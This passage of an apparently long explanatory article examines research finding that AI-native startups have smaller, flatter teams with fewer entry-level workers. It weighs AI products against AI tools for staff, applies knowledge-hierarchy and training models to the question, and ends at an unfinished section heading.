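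The results for senior and entry-level workers overlap because the shares add up to 100%. If the entry-level share is four points lower, the combined share of the higher levels must be four points higher. For example, if a startup of 20 people, four of them senior, had two fewer juniors, its senior share would be 22% instead of 20%. That is a relative difference of 11% without any extra senior hires. The table above implies that AI-native startups have about 10% fewer senior workers than their peers, even though senior workers make up a larger share of their teams.

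A lower share of managers means more non-managers for each manager. If managers made up 15% of staff at an ordinary startup, there would be 5.7 other employees for each manager. If their share were 15% lower, or 12.75%, there would be 6.8. The 15% starting point is hypothetical, but the change is modest at any realistic value. Most of the 36% difference in the number of managers comes from AI-native startups being smaller.

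### Flatter hierarchies

Kim and Koning found that hierarchies at AI-native firms were half a seniority level flatter than in the comparison group. BNP Paribas Fortis reports a median of three levels at AI-native firms and four in the comparison group. Meyer also put the difference at "about a seniority level", twice the figure in the study's abstract.

An average gap of half a level and a median gap of one level can both be correct, because companies have whole numbers of levels and the median therefore moves in whole steps. For example, if 45% of ordinary startups and 55% of AI startups had three levels or fewer, the medians would be four and three, a full level apart, though the shares differ by only ten percentage points. The medians may also come from groups that weren't matched on industry and cohort, in which case the AI startups' younger age would add to the gap.

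Some of these hierarchies are flatter because they have no entry-level workers. Hierarchy depth counts only the levels that have someone in them, so a startup without entry-level workers has one less level. This is common in small teams. In a company of eight where each person has a 27% chance of being entry-level, there is an 8% chance that nobody is. In a company of six where each person has a 23% chance, it is 21%. If the first company represents other startups and the second represents AI startups, empty bottom levels alone would make the AI startups about 0.13 levels flatter on average. The effect nearly disappears at larger companies.

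Revelio's seniority scores rank people's jobs but don't record reporting lines, so counting levels also reveals little about who reports to whom. A founder might directly supervise ten people across five levels of seniority, which most people would call a flat organisation, while a company with only three levels might pass every decision through two bosses. When the press describes AI-native startups as flat, readers will probably picture short chains of command. That is a reasonable guess for a company with few managers, but the scores don't measure it.

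### Who works at AI-native startups

In a passage Burleigh quotes, Kim and Koning report that AI-native startups have workforces with a larger share of men and of people with advanced degrees, and that their staff more often come from well-known universities and employers. The startups are concentrated in Silicon Valley. The comparison is with other startups, which already employ many men with good degrees, so the share of men could be only slightly higher. Burleigh and The Next Web give the direction of each difference but not its size.

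Part of the difference in gender probably comes from the larger share of engineers at AI startups. If 80% of engineers and 55% of other staff were men at both AI startups and other startups, a five-point rise in the engineer share would raise the male share by 1.25 points. The 18-point rise in PitchBook would raise it by 4.5 points.

Location could account for some of the prestigious résumés. Google, Meta and Stanford are all in Silicon Valley, so a startup there can recruit from them more easily than one in Denver can, regardless of its product. Kim and Koning's main comparison holds industry and cohort fixed. Comparing AI and non-AI startups within Silicon Valley would show how much of the difference in background remains.

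The Next Web quotes Kim and Koning's warning that "differential adoption rates may translate into widening performance gaps" if AI speeds up learning for the people who use it. By this reasoning, workers and founders at AI-native startups would gain experience with the tools sooner than everyone else. If those workers already come disproportionately from elite universities and employers, their lead would grow. The January 2025 staff records are consistent with people with strong credentials being more common at these companies. To test the rest of the argument, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether those who had worked at AI startups moved ahead of equally qualified people who had not.

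Advanced degrees also complicate the entry-level result. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 29 and joins a startup is in a first full-time job, but Revelio's model may well place them above the lowest level, because it takes account of age and their job title is likely to be something like "research scientist". A 22-year-old with a bachelor's degree who joins the same startup as a trainee would count as entry-level. If AI startups fill more of their first jobs with people who have doctorates and master's degrees, their entry-level share will be lower even if they hire just as many people straight from university. First jobs would still be available to people who had spent longer in education, but there would be fewer for those who could not afford the extra years.

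## Does the difference come from AI tools used by staff or from AI in the product?

Kim and Koning attribute the smaller, flatter teams mainly to AI in the product. When the product does the work for each customer, a company can add customers without hiring staff to serve them, whereas a company that only gives its employees AI assistants can still need people to do that work. Their evidence that AI products matter is stronger than their evidence that staff tools don't. The evidence on AI products also applies more clearly to headcount and hierarchy than to entry-level jobs.

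### One presentation, made two ways

Suppose a founder hires a design agency to make a 15-slide deck for a meeting with investors. Someone at the agency asks the founder what the deck has to achieve. A copywriter drafts the text, a designer lays it out, and a senior colleague checks the result. The founder then asks for changes, and the staff redo part of the work. They can use AI to draft text and generate images, but Antoine Buteau points out that each request still requires the same series of human tasks.

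Gamma, one of Kim and Koning's case studies, sells software that makes presentations. A customer describes the presentation they want, and the software produces it and makes any changes they request, without needing help from Gamma's staff. The company has about 30 employees and millions of users. Meyer writes that it reached $50 million in annual revenue within two years, which is about $1.7 million per employee.

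A simple formula captures the difference:

$$L = F + \frac{hQ}{160}$$

$L$ is the number of staff, $F$ is the number of staff a company needs regardless of how many requests it gets, $Q$ is the number of requests a month, and $h$ is the hours of staff time each request takes. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month.

If the agency spends 10 hours on a deck, then 1,600 decks a month take 100 people on top of $F$. AI tools that cut the time to 6 hours would reduce that to 60 people, but twice as many decks would still take twice as many people. At Gamma, $h$ is close to zero. If one deck in a thousand leads to a support request that takes half an hour, a million decks a month would take about three people.

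The agency might not shrink, because lower costs would let it cut prices and win more clients. If it made about 2,670 decks a month, it would still employ 100 people. AI tools can therefore make staff much more productive without making the company smaller.

In EO's YouTube video *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, Koning guesses that without generative AI, Gamma would have to employ tens or even hundreds of thousands of graphic designers. At 10 hours a deck, a million decks a month would take 62,500 people, so his guess is reasonable for that volume of work. But most of Gamma's users would never have paid an agency and would have made the slides themselves in a program like PowerPoint. Microsoft doesn't employ a designer for every PowerPoint user, so Gamma's small team is much less unusual when compared with another software company than with a design agency.

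FazeShift is a better example of what AI adds to ordinary software. Its product handles accounts receivable, the work of getting customers to pay what they owe. Conventional software can send invoices and match simple payments, but it struggles with cases such as a customer paying three invoices in one transfer and holding back money for damaged goods. According to Meyer, a conventional vendor needs people to build the exception handling for each client and an operations team to resolve whatever the software can't. FazeShift's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, do both jobs, and the company has ten employees. HCAMag says only that a conventional vendor would typically need a much larger staff, so the case shows how AI could reduce the number of employees needed, but not by how much.

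### Tool names in job postings

To test the process channel, Kim and Koning searched startups' job postings for mentions of tools that staff use, such as ChatGPT and the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. AI startups mentioned them about 2.6 times as often as other startups. But mentioning a tool did not predict a smaller headcount or a flatter hierarchy once Kim and Koning controlled for other variables.

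HCAMag concludes that only AI in the product explains the differences in organisation, but the study's abstract calls it just "a primary way" to scale up.

Job postings are a weak measure of how much staff use AI tools. By late 2024, a startup whose programmers all used Copilot had little reason to mention it in a posting, just as employers rarely mention web searches. Other startups may have named a tool to sound modern even though their staff seldom used it.

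An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the 2,233 startups with staff records use AI tools heavily, and 15% of the heavy users and 5% of the others name a tool in their job postings. Heavy users would then make up 75% of the startups that name a tool and 47% of those that don't. If heavy use made a startup 20% smaller, the startups that name a tool would be only about 6% smaller on average than those that don't.

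Kim and Koning would struggle to detect a gap of 6%. Only about 220 startups in this example name a tool, and startups vary widely in size. If the logarithm of headcount had a standard deviation of 1, which is another guess, the standard error of the gap would be about 7%. Kim and Koning could easily miss a real and fairly large effect of AI tools.

The number of postings could also bias the result. If each posting has a 10% chance of naming a tool, a startup with two postings has a 19% chance of naming one at least once, and a startup with ten has a 65% chance. Startups that post many jobs tend to be growing, so tool names would turn up more often at larger companies even if the tools let companies manage with fewer people. Using the share of postings that name a tool would avoid this problem, but it would not help with timing, since a startup that did most of its hiring in 2021 could not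 have mentioned ChatGPT in those postings.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the EO video, Koning describes an experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya advice from ChatGPT over WhatsApp. Profits and revenues fell by about 10% for owners who had been struggling, while those who had been doing well improved. The experiment was about business results, not staffing, but AI tools could similarly lead some startups to hire more people and others fewer.

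Purchase records would measure tool use more directly. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) links customers of GitHub, which sells Copilot, to Revelio's monthly staff data for 5,414 firms from January 2021 to June 2025. Before Copilot launched, the number of GitHub licences a firm bought correlated closely with its number of software engineers (0.68 in logarithms), which suggests that the two sets of records describe the same companies. The average firm is 47 years old and has 8,284 employees, so the results may not carry over to startups, but Kim and Koning could use the same method to run a much better test.

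### What the products do

To test whether the difference comes from AI in the product, Kim and Koning used a large language model to sort startups by the role AI plays in what they sell. Antoine Buteau reports that 43% of the AI-tagged Y Combinator startups sell products designed to fully automate a task, as FazeShift does. Another 24% sell products that help a worker do a task, such as software that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check. A further 15% sell infrastructure for other companies' AI, which could include a service for testing models.

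Companies that embed AI in the product employ roughly 10 fewer people than comparable companies, according to HCAMag. The average non-AI startup in the Y Combinator sample has about 42 employees, so a gap of 10 is about 24%, close to the overall gap of 25%. This is to be expected, because the three types of product account for 82% of the AI-tagged startups, so the two gaps describe mostly the same companies. The ten-person gap therefore largely repeats the main finding and adds little evidence about the cause.

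The comparison between the two tests is also biased towards the product channel, because AI in the product is measured better than tool use. Every startup has a product description, but tool use appears in a job posting only by chance. If startups with AI products also use more AI tools, the product's estimated effect in a regression will include part of the tools' effect.

Suppose that 80% of startups with AI products use tools heavily, compared with 40% of other startups, and that heavy use makes a company 15% smaller. Startups with AI products would then be about 6% smaller even if the product itself made no difference, and adjusting for tool use with a noisy measure based on postings would barely correct the error. With the same rates of use, heavy tool use would have to cut headcount by about half to produce the whole 25% gap. That seems too large an effect for the chatbots and coding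 assistants of 2020 to 2024. Tools could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Kim and Koning could learn more by comparing AI startups that sell full automation with those that help workers and those in infrastructure. If the product channel is the main cause, the automation startups should have the smallest teams relative to their peers. A startup that helps workers, for example by selling contract-drafting software to lawyers, works much like an ordinary software company, so its team should be closer to the usual size. If teams were equally small in all three groups, the cause would more likely be something the groups share, such as the kind of people who found AI startups. The percentages amount to about 425 automation startups, 240 that help workers and 150 in infrastructure, which is enough for a rough comparison.

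### Why the gap is widest in services

AI-native services firms are roughly 70% smaller than their peers and nearly a full seniority level flatter. This is better evidence for the product channel than either of the tests above. Tutoring, healthcare and customer support traditionally take a person's time for every customer, so $h$ is large and a product that does the work can greatly reduce the number of employees needed. AI tools for staff would not produce the same pattern, because from 2020 to 2024 they were at least as useful to programmers at software companies as to tutors or nurses.

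The services result also suggests that, despite the 25% average, AI-native startups in some industries may be hardly any smaller than their peers. If services startups counted for a fifth of the overall estimate, a 70% gap among them would leave a gap of about 6% among all the others, and if they counted for a quarter, it would leave none. This calculation treats both figures as proportional gaps from the same kind of regression, and the real weight of services could be well below a fifth.

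Part of the 70% could come from comparing different kinds of business. A healthcare startup might run clinics or sell software to them. Suppose a startup that runs clinics has 60 employees and one that sells software has 15, with or without AI. If the non-AI group is half clinics and half software, it averages 37.5 employees. If the AI group is all software, it averages 15, which is 60% fewer, only because it includes no clinics.

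Kim and Koning classified startups by business type, which should remove some of this problem. Removing all of it would also remove part of the effect they want to measure. If an AI startup can treat patients with software where its founders would once have had to open clinics, its choice of software over clinics is how the product channel works. But a startup that sells appointment-booking software does a different job from a clinic and would have been small anyway.

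Meyer's comparison of two mental-health companies, Legion Health and Intellect, seems to avoid this difficulty because both offer care to patients. Legion Health does so through an AI psychiatry platform and Intellect through human therapists, but Meyer describes the underlying service as the same.

Intellect has 446 employees, 16 times as many as Legion Health's 28, but it may also treat more people. If it has 16 times as many patients, both companies need the same number of staff per patient. Their services could also differ. Psychiatrists often prescribe medication and can review a patient's progress in a short appointment, while a session with a therapist usually takes most of an hour. Clinicians who work for either company as contractors may also not appear in its headcount.

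Pairs like this help readers see how a product could replace staff, because they can identify the jobs that one company has and the other doesn't. Gamma also proves that a company of 30 people can reach $50 million in revenue, which no average could establish. But Kim and Koning's Y Combinator sample contains almost 1.9 million possible pairs of an AI startup and a non-AI startup, so someone arguing the opposite could surely find one in which the AI startup is far larger. Successful companies also make better case studies than failed ones, but a startup can stay at ten people because nobody bought its AI product, rather than because AI replaced staff.

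### Do the tests cover entry-level jobs?

Antoine Buteau and HCAMag report results on headcount and hierarchy for the two channels, but neither reports a test of whether AI products or AI tools predict a lower entry-level share. AI in the product may explain why AI startups are small without explaining why juniors make up a smaller share of their staff.

AI tools could reduce the entry-level share without changing headcount. For example, experienced programmers at a startup with 20 employees, five of them entry-level, might start using Copilot for the simple coding they used to give to beginners. When one junior leaves, the startup hires a senior engineer instead. Its entry-level share falls from 25% to 20%, but it still has 20 employees, so a test of headcount would show no effect from the tools. Its hierarchy would be no flatter either, since it still has four people at the lowest level.

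AI products could also lower the entry-level share if they take over work that employs many beginners. In the earlier example of an ordinary startup with 20 employees and an AI-native peer with 15, about two of the five missing jobs are entry-level. That is 40%, compared with 27% of all jobs at the ordinary startup. Beginners could easily hold 40% of the jobs answering routine support questions or chasing unpaid invoices, but they probably hold a smaller share of the jobs designing the software.

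Kim and Koning already have the data to compare the two explanations. They could repeat both tests with the entry-level share as the outcome, and then check whether the share is lowest at startups that sell full automation. Better data on tool use would still be important, because a noisy measure could hide an effect on junior jobs, as it could for headcount.

### A similar pattern in US Census data

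Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction across American businesses of all kinds in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They used AI questions that the US Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from November 2025. The survey asked businesses directly whether their workers used AI for particular tasks, which is a better measure of AI use than job postings. About 117,000 businesses answered, though the response rate was only around 10%, according to a poster by Bonney and colleagues.

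Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. In 23%, workers used it for their own tasks, most often writing. These groups overlap only partly, since some workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it for tasks.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions, and those that had invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their headcount. After accounting for these two factors, they found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and reductions in headcount. Only 2% of firms reported such reductions.

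This supports Kim and Koning's finding that giving staff AI tools does little by itself to reduce headcount, but it is not specific to AI in the product. A firm that uses AI throughout its marketing department has changed how its staff work, which Kim and Koning would call the process channel. The important difference in the Census data seems to be between adding a tool to an existing job and reorganising the work around AI. A startup with AI in its product has usually reorganised its work in this way, but so has an insurer that redesigns how it handles claims.

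Kim and Koning's field experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, also suggests that reorganising work matters. In the EO video, Koning describes what appears to be the same experiment. He says founders who learned to look for places to apply AI in their companies got about 20% more done each week and were more likely to have customers and revenue. They also wanted to raise about $250,000 less from investors, which could mean they planned to hire fewer people or expected more revenue from sales. Many of the changes were to the founders' internal workflows, so the process channel may be stronger than the job-postings test suggests.

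The Census survey and the startup study also measure different kinds of job loss. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* counts firms that say AI has reduced their employment. FazeShift would not report a reduction, because it never hired the operations team that a conventional vendor needs. The survey could therefore find very few job cuts at established employers even if Kim and Koning found much smaller teams at startups.

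## Why would a firm built around AI need fewer juniors in particular?

A startup that sells an AI product can manage with a small team, but a small team could still have the usual mix of beginners and experienced staff. Its entry-level share falls only if AI removes junior jobs faster than senior ones. The most likely reason it would do so is that AI does routine work by itself, supervised by people who know enough to correct its mistakes. But beginners often gain the most when employers give their staff an AI assistant, which this explanation needs to account for.

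### Beginners with AI assistants

According to HCAMag, Kim and Koning point out that their entry-level result conflicts with research in which AI tools help less experienced workers most on individual tasks.

The best-known example is a study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A large company gave its agents an AI assistant for their conversations with customers. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour on average. Fewer agents quit, too. Newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the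 assistant did little for the most skilled.

The assistant may have worked by passing on what good agents do, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026) finds the evidence consistent with this. A beginner can send a good reply that the assistant suggests, while an expert would have written something similar anyway.

An AI assistant that helps beginners more than experienced workers seems to favour hiring juniors. In an invented example, a beginner earns $20 an hour and resolves two issues in that time, while an experienced agent earns $27 and resolves three. The beginner costs $10 per issue and the experienced agent $9, so the company prefers the experienced agent. If an assistant raises the beginner's output by 30% and leaves the experienced agent's unchanged, the beginner costs $7.69 per issue and becomes the better hire. By this reasoning, the companies that use AI most should employ the most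 juniors.

*Generative AI in Action* describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, so agents may not have solved as many more problems as the shorter chats suggest. The tool also slowed the best agents by disrupting the way they worked, which again suggests that AI helps beginners more.

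### Why more output per junior need not mean more juniors

If a company receives a fixed number of support requests and each agent handles 14% more of them, 88 agents can do the work of 100. The company would need all 100 again only if requests rose by 14%.

More generally, if a company passes on its savings to customers, the number of juniors it needs changes from $J_0$ to

$$J = J_0 A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

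where $A$ is the factor by which AI raises a junior's output and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the amount of work grows when its cost falls by 1%. With $A = 1.14$, the company needs 6% fewer juniors if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and 14% more if it is 2. Support work is probably near the low end, because customers don't have more problems just because the company can answer them cheaply. Demand for new software may respond much more.

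This explains why a company might employ fewer juniors, but not why juniors would make up a smaller *share* of its staff. If the AI assistant makes beginners better value than experienced agents, the company should cut experienced agents first.

A beginner with an AI assistant may cost $7.69 per issue, but software that answers without an agent might cost a few cents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who had an AI assistant with agents who did not, so their results are little help in predicting what a company would do if it could leave out the agent. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has done this, using OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer-service roles.

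Automation also makes the remaining work harder. If software answers the 70 of every 100 requests that are simple, the company still needs people for the other 30, which beginners are least able to handle. The assistant's benefits for beginners no longer matter much, because the software now does the work on which they were catching up.

### Knowledge hierarchies

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a theory of why companies employ beginners and experts together. An expert's time is scarce, and most problems don't need an expert. So less knowledgeable workers try every problem first and pass on only the ones they can't solve. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy.

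Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of the theory. Each worker can solve a fraction $z$ of the problems that come up and asks a more knowledgeable colleague, whom they call a solver, about the rest. Each question takes a fraction $h$ of the time a worker spends on a problem. The number of workers $n$ that one solver can support is then

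$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

Suppose each junior takes on one problem a day, can solve 60% of problems, and asks a senior colleague about the rest. Each question takes half a day of the senior's time, so five juniors, with two questions a day, fill the senior's day. If the senior can solve 90% of all problems, the team of six solves 4.5 a day. Working alone on one problem a day, the senior would solve 0.9.

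Suppose the company replaces the juniors with AI agents that can also solve 60% of problems. The senior still answers two questions a day and the company still solves 4.5 problems, but it now has one employee, the senior, instead of six.

An AI assistant also helps deal with routine problems, but it adds junior jobs instead of removing them all. If juniors consult it before they ask the senior, and can then solve 80% of problems, each junior needs half as much of the senior's time. The senior can support ten juniors, twice as many as without AI, and the company can solve nine problems a day.

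Real startups fall well short of either extreme. At an ordinary startup with 20 employees, about 5.4 of them entry-level, removing one junior would lower the entry-level share from 27% to 23%. That is the whole gap Kim and Koning found, so AI would have to do only a little routine work to produce it.

The gap in headcount is harder to explain this way. The AI-native peer has about five fewer employees, and about three of those missing jobs are above entry level. If all five were entry-level jobs, its entry-level share would be under 3%. AI-native startups therefore seem to do without some of the people who handle exceptions as well as those who do the routine work. At FazeShift, for example, AI agents also handle the exceptions.

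### What Ide and Talamàs predict

The outcome in the six-person example depends on whether AI can take on a problem or only give advice. Ide and Talamàs make the same distinction for a whole economy. Autonomous AI can take on problems by itself as a co-worker or advise a person as a co-pilot, while non-autonomous AI can only be a co-pilot.

They also distinguish AI by how much it knows. Basic AI has the knowledge of someone who did routine work before AI arrived, and advanced AI has the knowledge of someone who solved the harder problems. People differ in knowledge, all AI agents have the same amount, and computing power is plentiful enough that the shortage is of human time. Ide and Talamàs published a later version of the model in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, but the 2024 version contains the fullest predictions about firms:

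| Kind of AI | People move towards | Output of the smallest and largest firms | People who work directly with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | harder problems | both fall | experts who direct AI, and sometimes beginners whom AI advises |
| Autonomous, advanced | routine work | both rise | beginners whom AI advises, and sometimes experts who direct AI |
| Non-autonomous, basic | routine work | smallest falls, largest rises | beginners whom AI advises |
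| Non-autonomous, advanced | routine work | both rise | beginners whom AI advises |

Basic autonomous AI supplies cheap routine labour. The best experts switch from helping people to directing AI agents, and the most capable routine workers move up to take their place helping colleagues. Advanced AI instead supplies cheap expertise, so more people can do routine work with its help, and the least knowledgeable experts lose their positions.

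Ide and Talamàs measure firm size by output, while Kim and Koning count employees, so their predictions can't be compared directly with Kim and Koning's results. But average headcounts can be calculated from a simulation in the 2024 version of Ide and Talamàs's paper. In it, 100 million people form 23.6 million firms before AI arrives, an average of 4.2 people per firm. With basic autonomous AI, there are 46.7 million two-layer firms, so the average is at most 2.1 people. With advanced autonomous AI, there are 29.3 million, so the average is at most 3.4.

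This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because Ide and Talamàs prove that autonomous AI always increases the number of two-layer firms. In the case they focus on, everyone already works in a two-layer firm before AI, so having more of these firms means fewer people in each on average. The model predicts small teams with both basic and advanced autonomous AI, so we can't tell from the startups' small teams which kind they have.

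The mix of staff is more informative. In the simulation, the share of people working on the harder problems rises from 24% before AI to 47% with basic autonomous AI, but falls in the other three cases. AI-native startups have a larger share of senior workers and a smaller share of juniors, so basic autonomous AI matches them best.

Ide and Talamàs predict that basic autonomous AI makes firms less productive, but they count the time of AI agents as an input. Output per person can still rise, which helps reconcile their prediction with HCAMag's report that AI startups in the PitchBook sample have valuations per employee 76% higher than other startups. Valuation is, however, an imperfect measure of productivity. In Ide and Talamàs's simulation, the most knowledgeable expert has about 8.5 workers before AI, and the team solves 8.5 problems. With basic AI, the same expert directs about 3.5 AI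 agents and solves 3.5 problems. Output falls by almost 60%, but output per person rises from 0.9 to 3.5 because the expert is the only person left on the team.

All these predictions compare an economy before and after AI, but Kim and Koning compared two groups of startups at the same time, which is closer to the last column of the table. If AI could only advise, the firms that used it would employ the least knowledgeable people, so AI-native startups would be more junior than their peers. Kim and Koning found that they were less junior. The advanced degrees and prestigious former employers that Burleigh mentions also make sense if the most knowledgeable people direct AI agents.

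The comparison is less decisive about advanced AI. If autonomous AI is capable enough, Ide and Talamàs predict "superstar" firms in which a single expert directs AI agents and produces more than the largest firms did before. They call this "scale without mass", a phrase from earlier research on companies with large sales and few employees. Gamma looks more like a superstar firm than like the shrunken firms they predict for basic AI. Advanced AI could lead to some companies of experts and others full of beginners with AI advisers, so AI-native startups could on average employ either more or fewer juniors.

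The simple model also leaves out much that matters to a real startup. Its experts answer questions but don't manage anyone. Real seniors include both managers and specialists, and only the specialists make up a larger share of staff at AI-native startups. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always enough work to employ everyone and that nobody learns on the job.

### AI and judgment

Experts who direct AI need to be able to tell when it is wrong. If that ability now matters more, companies will pay for experience even where AI could help a beginner produce more.

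The earlier example shows how AI can magnify small differences between experts. Working alone, a senior who can solve 95% of problems would solve only 0.05 more a day than one who can solve 90%. If each directs ten AI agents that can each solve 80% by themselves, the difference grows to 0.5 a day. Garicano (2025) makes this argument in *AI and the Future of Talent* about the top of the labour market, where AI lets people apply a small advantage in judgment to far more work.

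The best evidence that poor judgment can make AI do more harm than good comes from the Kenyan experiment that Koning helped run. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

The researchers found no clear effect on average revenues or profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for struggling owners, while a working-paper version by Otis and colleagues reports about 8%. Owners whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference between the two groups, more than 0.2 standard deviations, is more certain than the estimate for either group.

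The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different advice. A support agent's AI assistant proposes a reply to a particular customer, and a beginner can usually use it as is. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales may get five suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and has to decide which suits the shop.

Whether this result still holds depends on why the weaker owners lost money. In an invented example, a good suggestion raises profits by 20% and a bad one lowers them by 20%. If only one suggestion in four is good, an owner who picks at random loses 10% on average, while an owner who picks a good one seven times in eight gains 15%. These rates roughly reproduce the Kenyan results. If a better model made three suggestions in four good, the owner who picks at random would gain 10%, and the gap between the two owners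 would shrink from 25 points to five.

HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* describes the experiment as dating from early in the generative AI era. In the EO video, Koning says he would expect exactly the same results from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus, both much newer than GPT-4. He may be right if the problem is that the AI knows too little about the particular shop, because a more capable model would not fix that by itself. But this is his opinion, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with those models.

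Weak business owners also differ from junior employees, since an owner can struggle after 20 years in business and a new graduate can have excellent judgment. A junior also has colleagues who can reject a bad idea before it costs money, though checking a junior's work takes senior time that a small startup may not have. The Kenyan results make it plausible that AI-native startups pay for judgment, but they don't show that judgment comes from experience.

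In the EO video, Koning suggests a way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. He calls AI an equaliser for existing work, because everyone can now write clean prose or make decent slides, and an amplifier for people building a new kind of business. Startups do more of that building, and they may look for people with a record of it.

### How juniors pay for their training

Companies also hire beginners for the skilled workers they will become. *The AI Becker problem*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, describes an old economic problem with this. Gary Becker, an American economist, argued that employers won't pay to teach skills useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. Beginners would gain from paying for the training themselves, but most don't have the money and can't easily borrow it.

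Firms usually recover the cost of training juniors through the work those juniors do. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it earns back that cost before the associate is ready to leave. The associate accepts dull work, and often less pay than the work is worth, in return for learning from the partners.

AI that reviews contracts for a few dollars breaks this bargain, even if the associate would have become an excellent lawyer. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) find that whether the bargain survives depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio. The paper's later version defines this as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant $e$ (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable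 for the employer as it was before AI. Below $e$, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it.

A stripped-down calculation shows where $e$ comes from. A graduate produces $X$ a year, and a trainee with partial knowledge produces less. The employer keeps everything the trainee produces, and the trainee can leave at any time with whatever they have learned so far. If the trainee discounts the future at a rate $r$ and training ends at time $T$, they will stay only while their knowledge at time $t$ would let them produce no more than

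$$X e^{-r(T-t)}$$

a year elsewhere. The employer therefore teaches just slowly enough to keep them. With the same discount rate, the present value of the trainee's work is $XTe^{-rT}$, which is largest when $T = 1/r$. At that length of training, the trainee starts with $1/e$ of a graduate's output, or about 37%.

If AI can do everything below that level, the employer loses nothing, because it never planned to earn money from work that simple. If AI can do more, the employer has to teach the trainee up to AI's level before earning anything, and has less left to offer in exchange for further work. With a discount rate of 25% and no change in what graduates produce, the results are:

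| AI's output, relative to a graduate's | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Employer's gain, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 4 years | 1.47 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 years | 1.39 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 11 months | 0.71 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 2.5 months | 0.19 |

The employer's gain from training falls slowly at first and then quickly. At 50%, training is much shorter but almost as profitable as before. At 95%, the gain is so small that recruiting a beginner could easily cost more.

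AI can also have the opposite effect by making graduates more valuable. If it doubles a graduate's output, AI that could produce 80% of the old output can produce only 40% of the new. In that case, training would last 3.7 years and be worth about twice as much to the employer as before AI. Luis Rayo, Garicano's co-author, called this "a race between the two" effects (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

This bargain suits startups poorly with or without AI, because a company that may close next year can't credibly promise four years of training. Ordinary startups still fill about a quarter of their jobs with entry-level workers, presumably because those workers are useful straight away. If AI does the work that made them useful, a startup has less reason to hire and teach them.

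A startup can instead hire people already trained by other employers. AI-native startups recruit more from prestigious employers than their peers do, which fits this explanation but would also fit a preference for strong candidates. The strategy works for each startup as long as employers such as Google and the banks keep training people. If every employer followed it, there would eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

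The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose people spend 30 years in senior jobs, so that a thirtieth of them retire each year. If the number of newly trained replacements fell by 15%, the supply of senior workers would shrink by half a percent a year, or about 5% over ten years. Wages for experienced staff might not rise enough to alarm employers until many of the people they should have trained had settled into other careers. By then AI might also do the senior work, in which case there would be no shortage.

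### The case for hiring more juniors

AI could also make training faster and less demanding of senior staff's time. A beginner can ask a model hundreds of basic questions without interrupting anyone. In the earlier example, a junior who can solve 80% of problems with an AI assistant's help takes up a tenth of a senior's day instead of a fifth. That would matter most at a small startup, where senior time is scarce.

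In the support-agent study, new agents became productive sooner, and lower turnover gave the company longer to recover what it had spent training them. If the same happened with junior programmers, a startup could get useful work from them within weeks and might have less reason to pay for experience.

However, people can produce better work with an assistant without learning from it. A support agent who sends the suggested replies may be no better at the job than before if the assistant goes down. Employers who want future senior staff need to know whether juniors are picking up the reasoning behind the suggestions, which output per hour doesn't measure.

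Ide and Talamàs describe a 2022 survey in which the legal software company Litera asked more than 200 mergers and acquisitions lawyers about AI tools for routine tasks such as document review. Many worried that the tools took away work that junior lawyers used to learn from. Most also agreed that the tools freed juniors for more complex work, including legal analysis and dealing with clients. Whether the complex work makes up for the lost training probably depends on how much time senior lawyers spend on it with juniors. Ide and Talamàs also cite research on investment banks where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over some of their tasks.

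Faster learning could contribute to the low entry-level share at AI-native startups, because juniors who earn promotion sooner spend less time at entry level. Revelio's job histories could help test this, since they show when each person started an entry-level job and when they were promoted. If juniors at AI-native startups are promoted sooner than juniors at other startups of the same age, some of the missing entry-level workers have moved up to the next level. If they take just as long, or more of them leave without a promotion, the startups are offering fewer people entry-level jobs.

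## Does building around AI cause the smaller, more senior teams?

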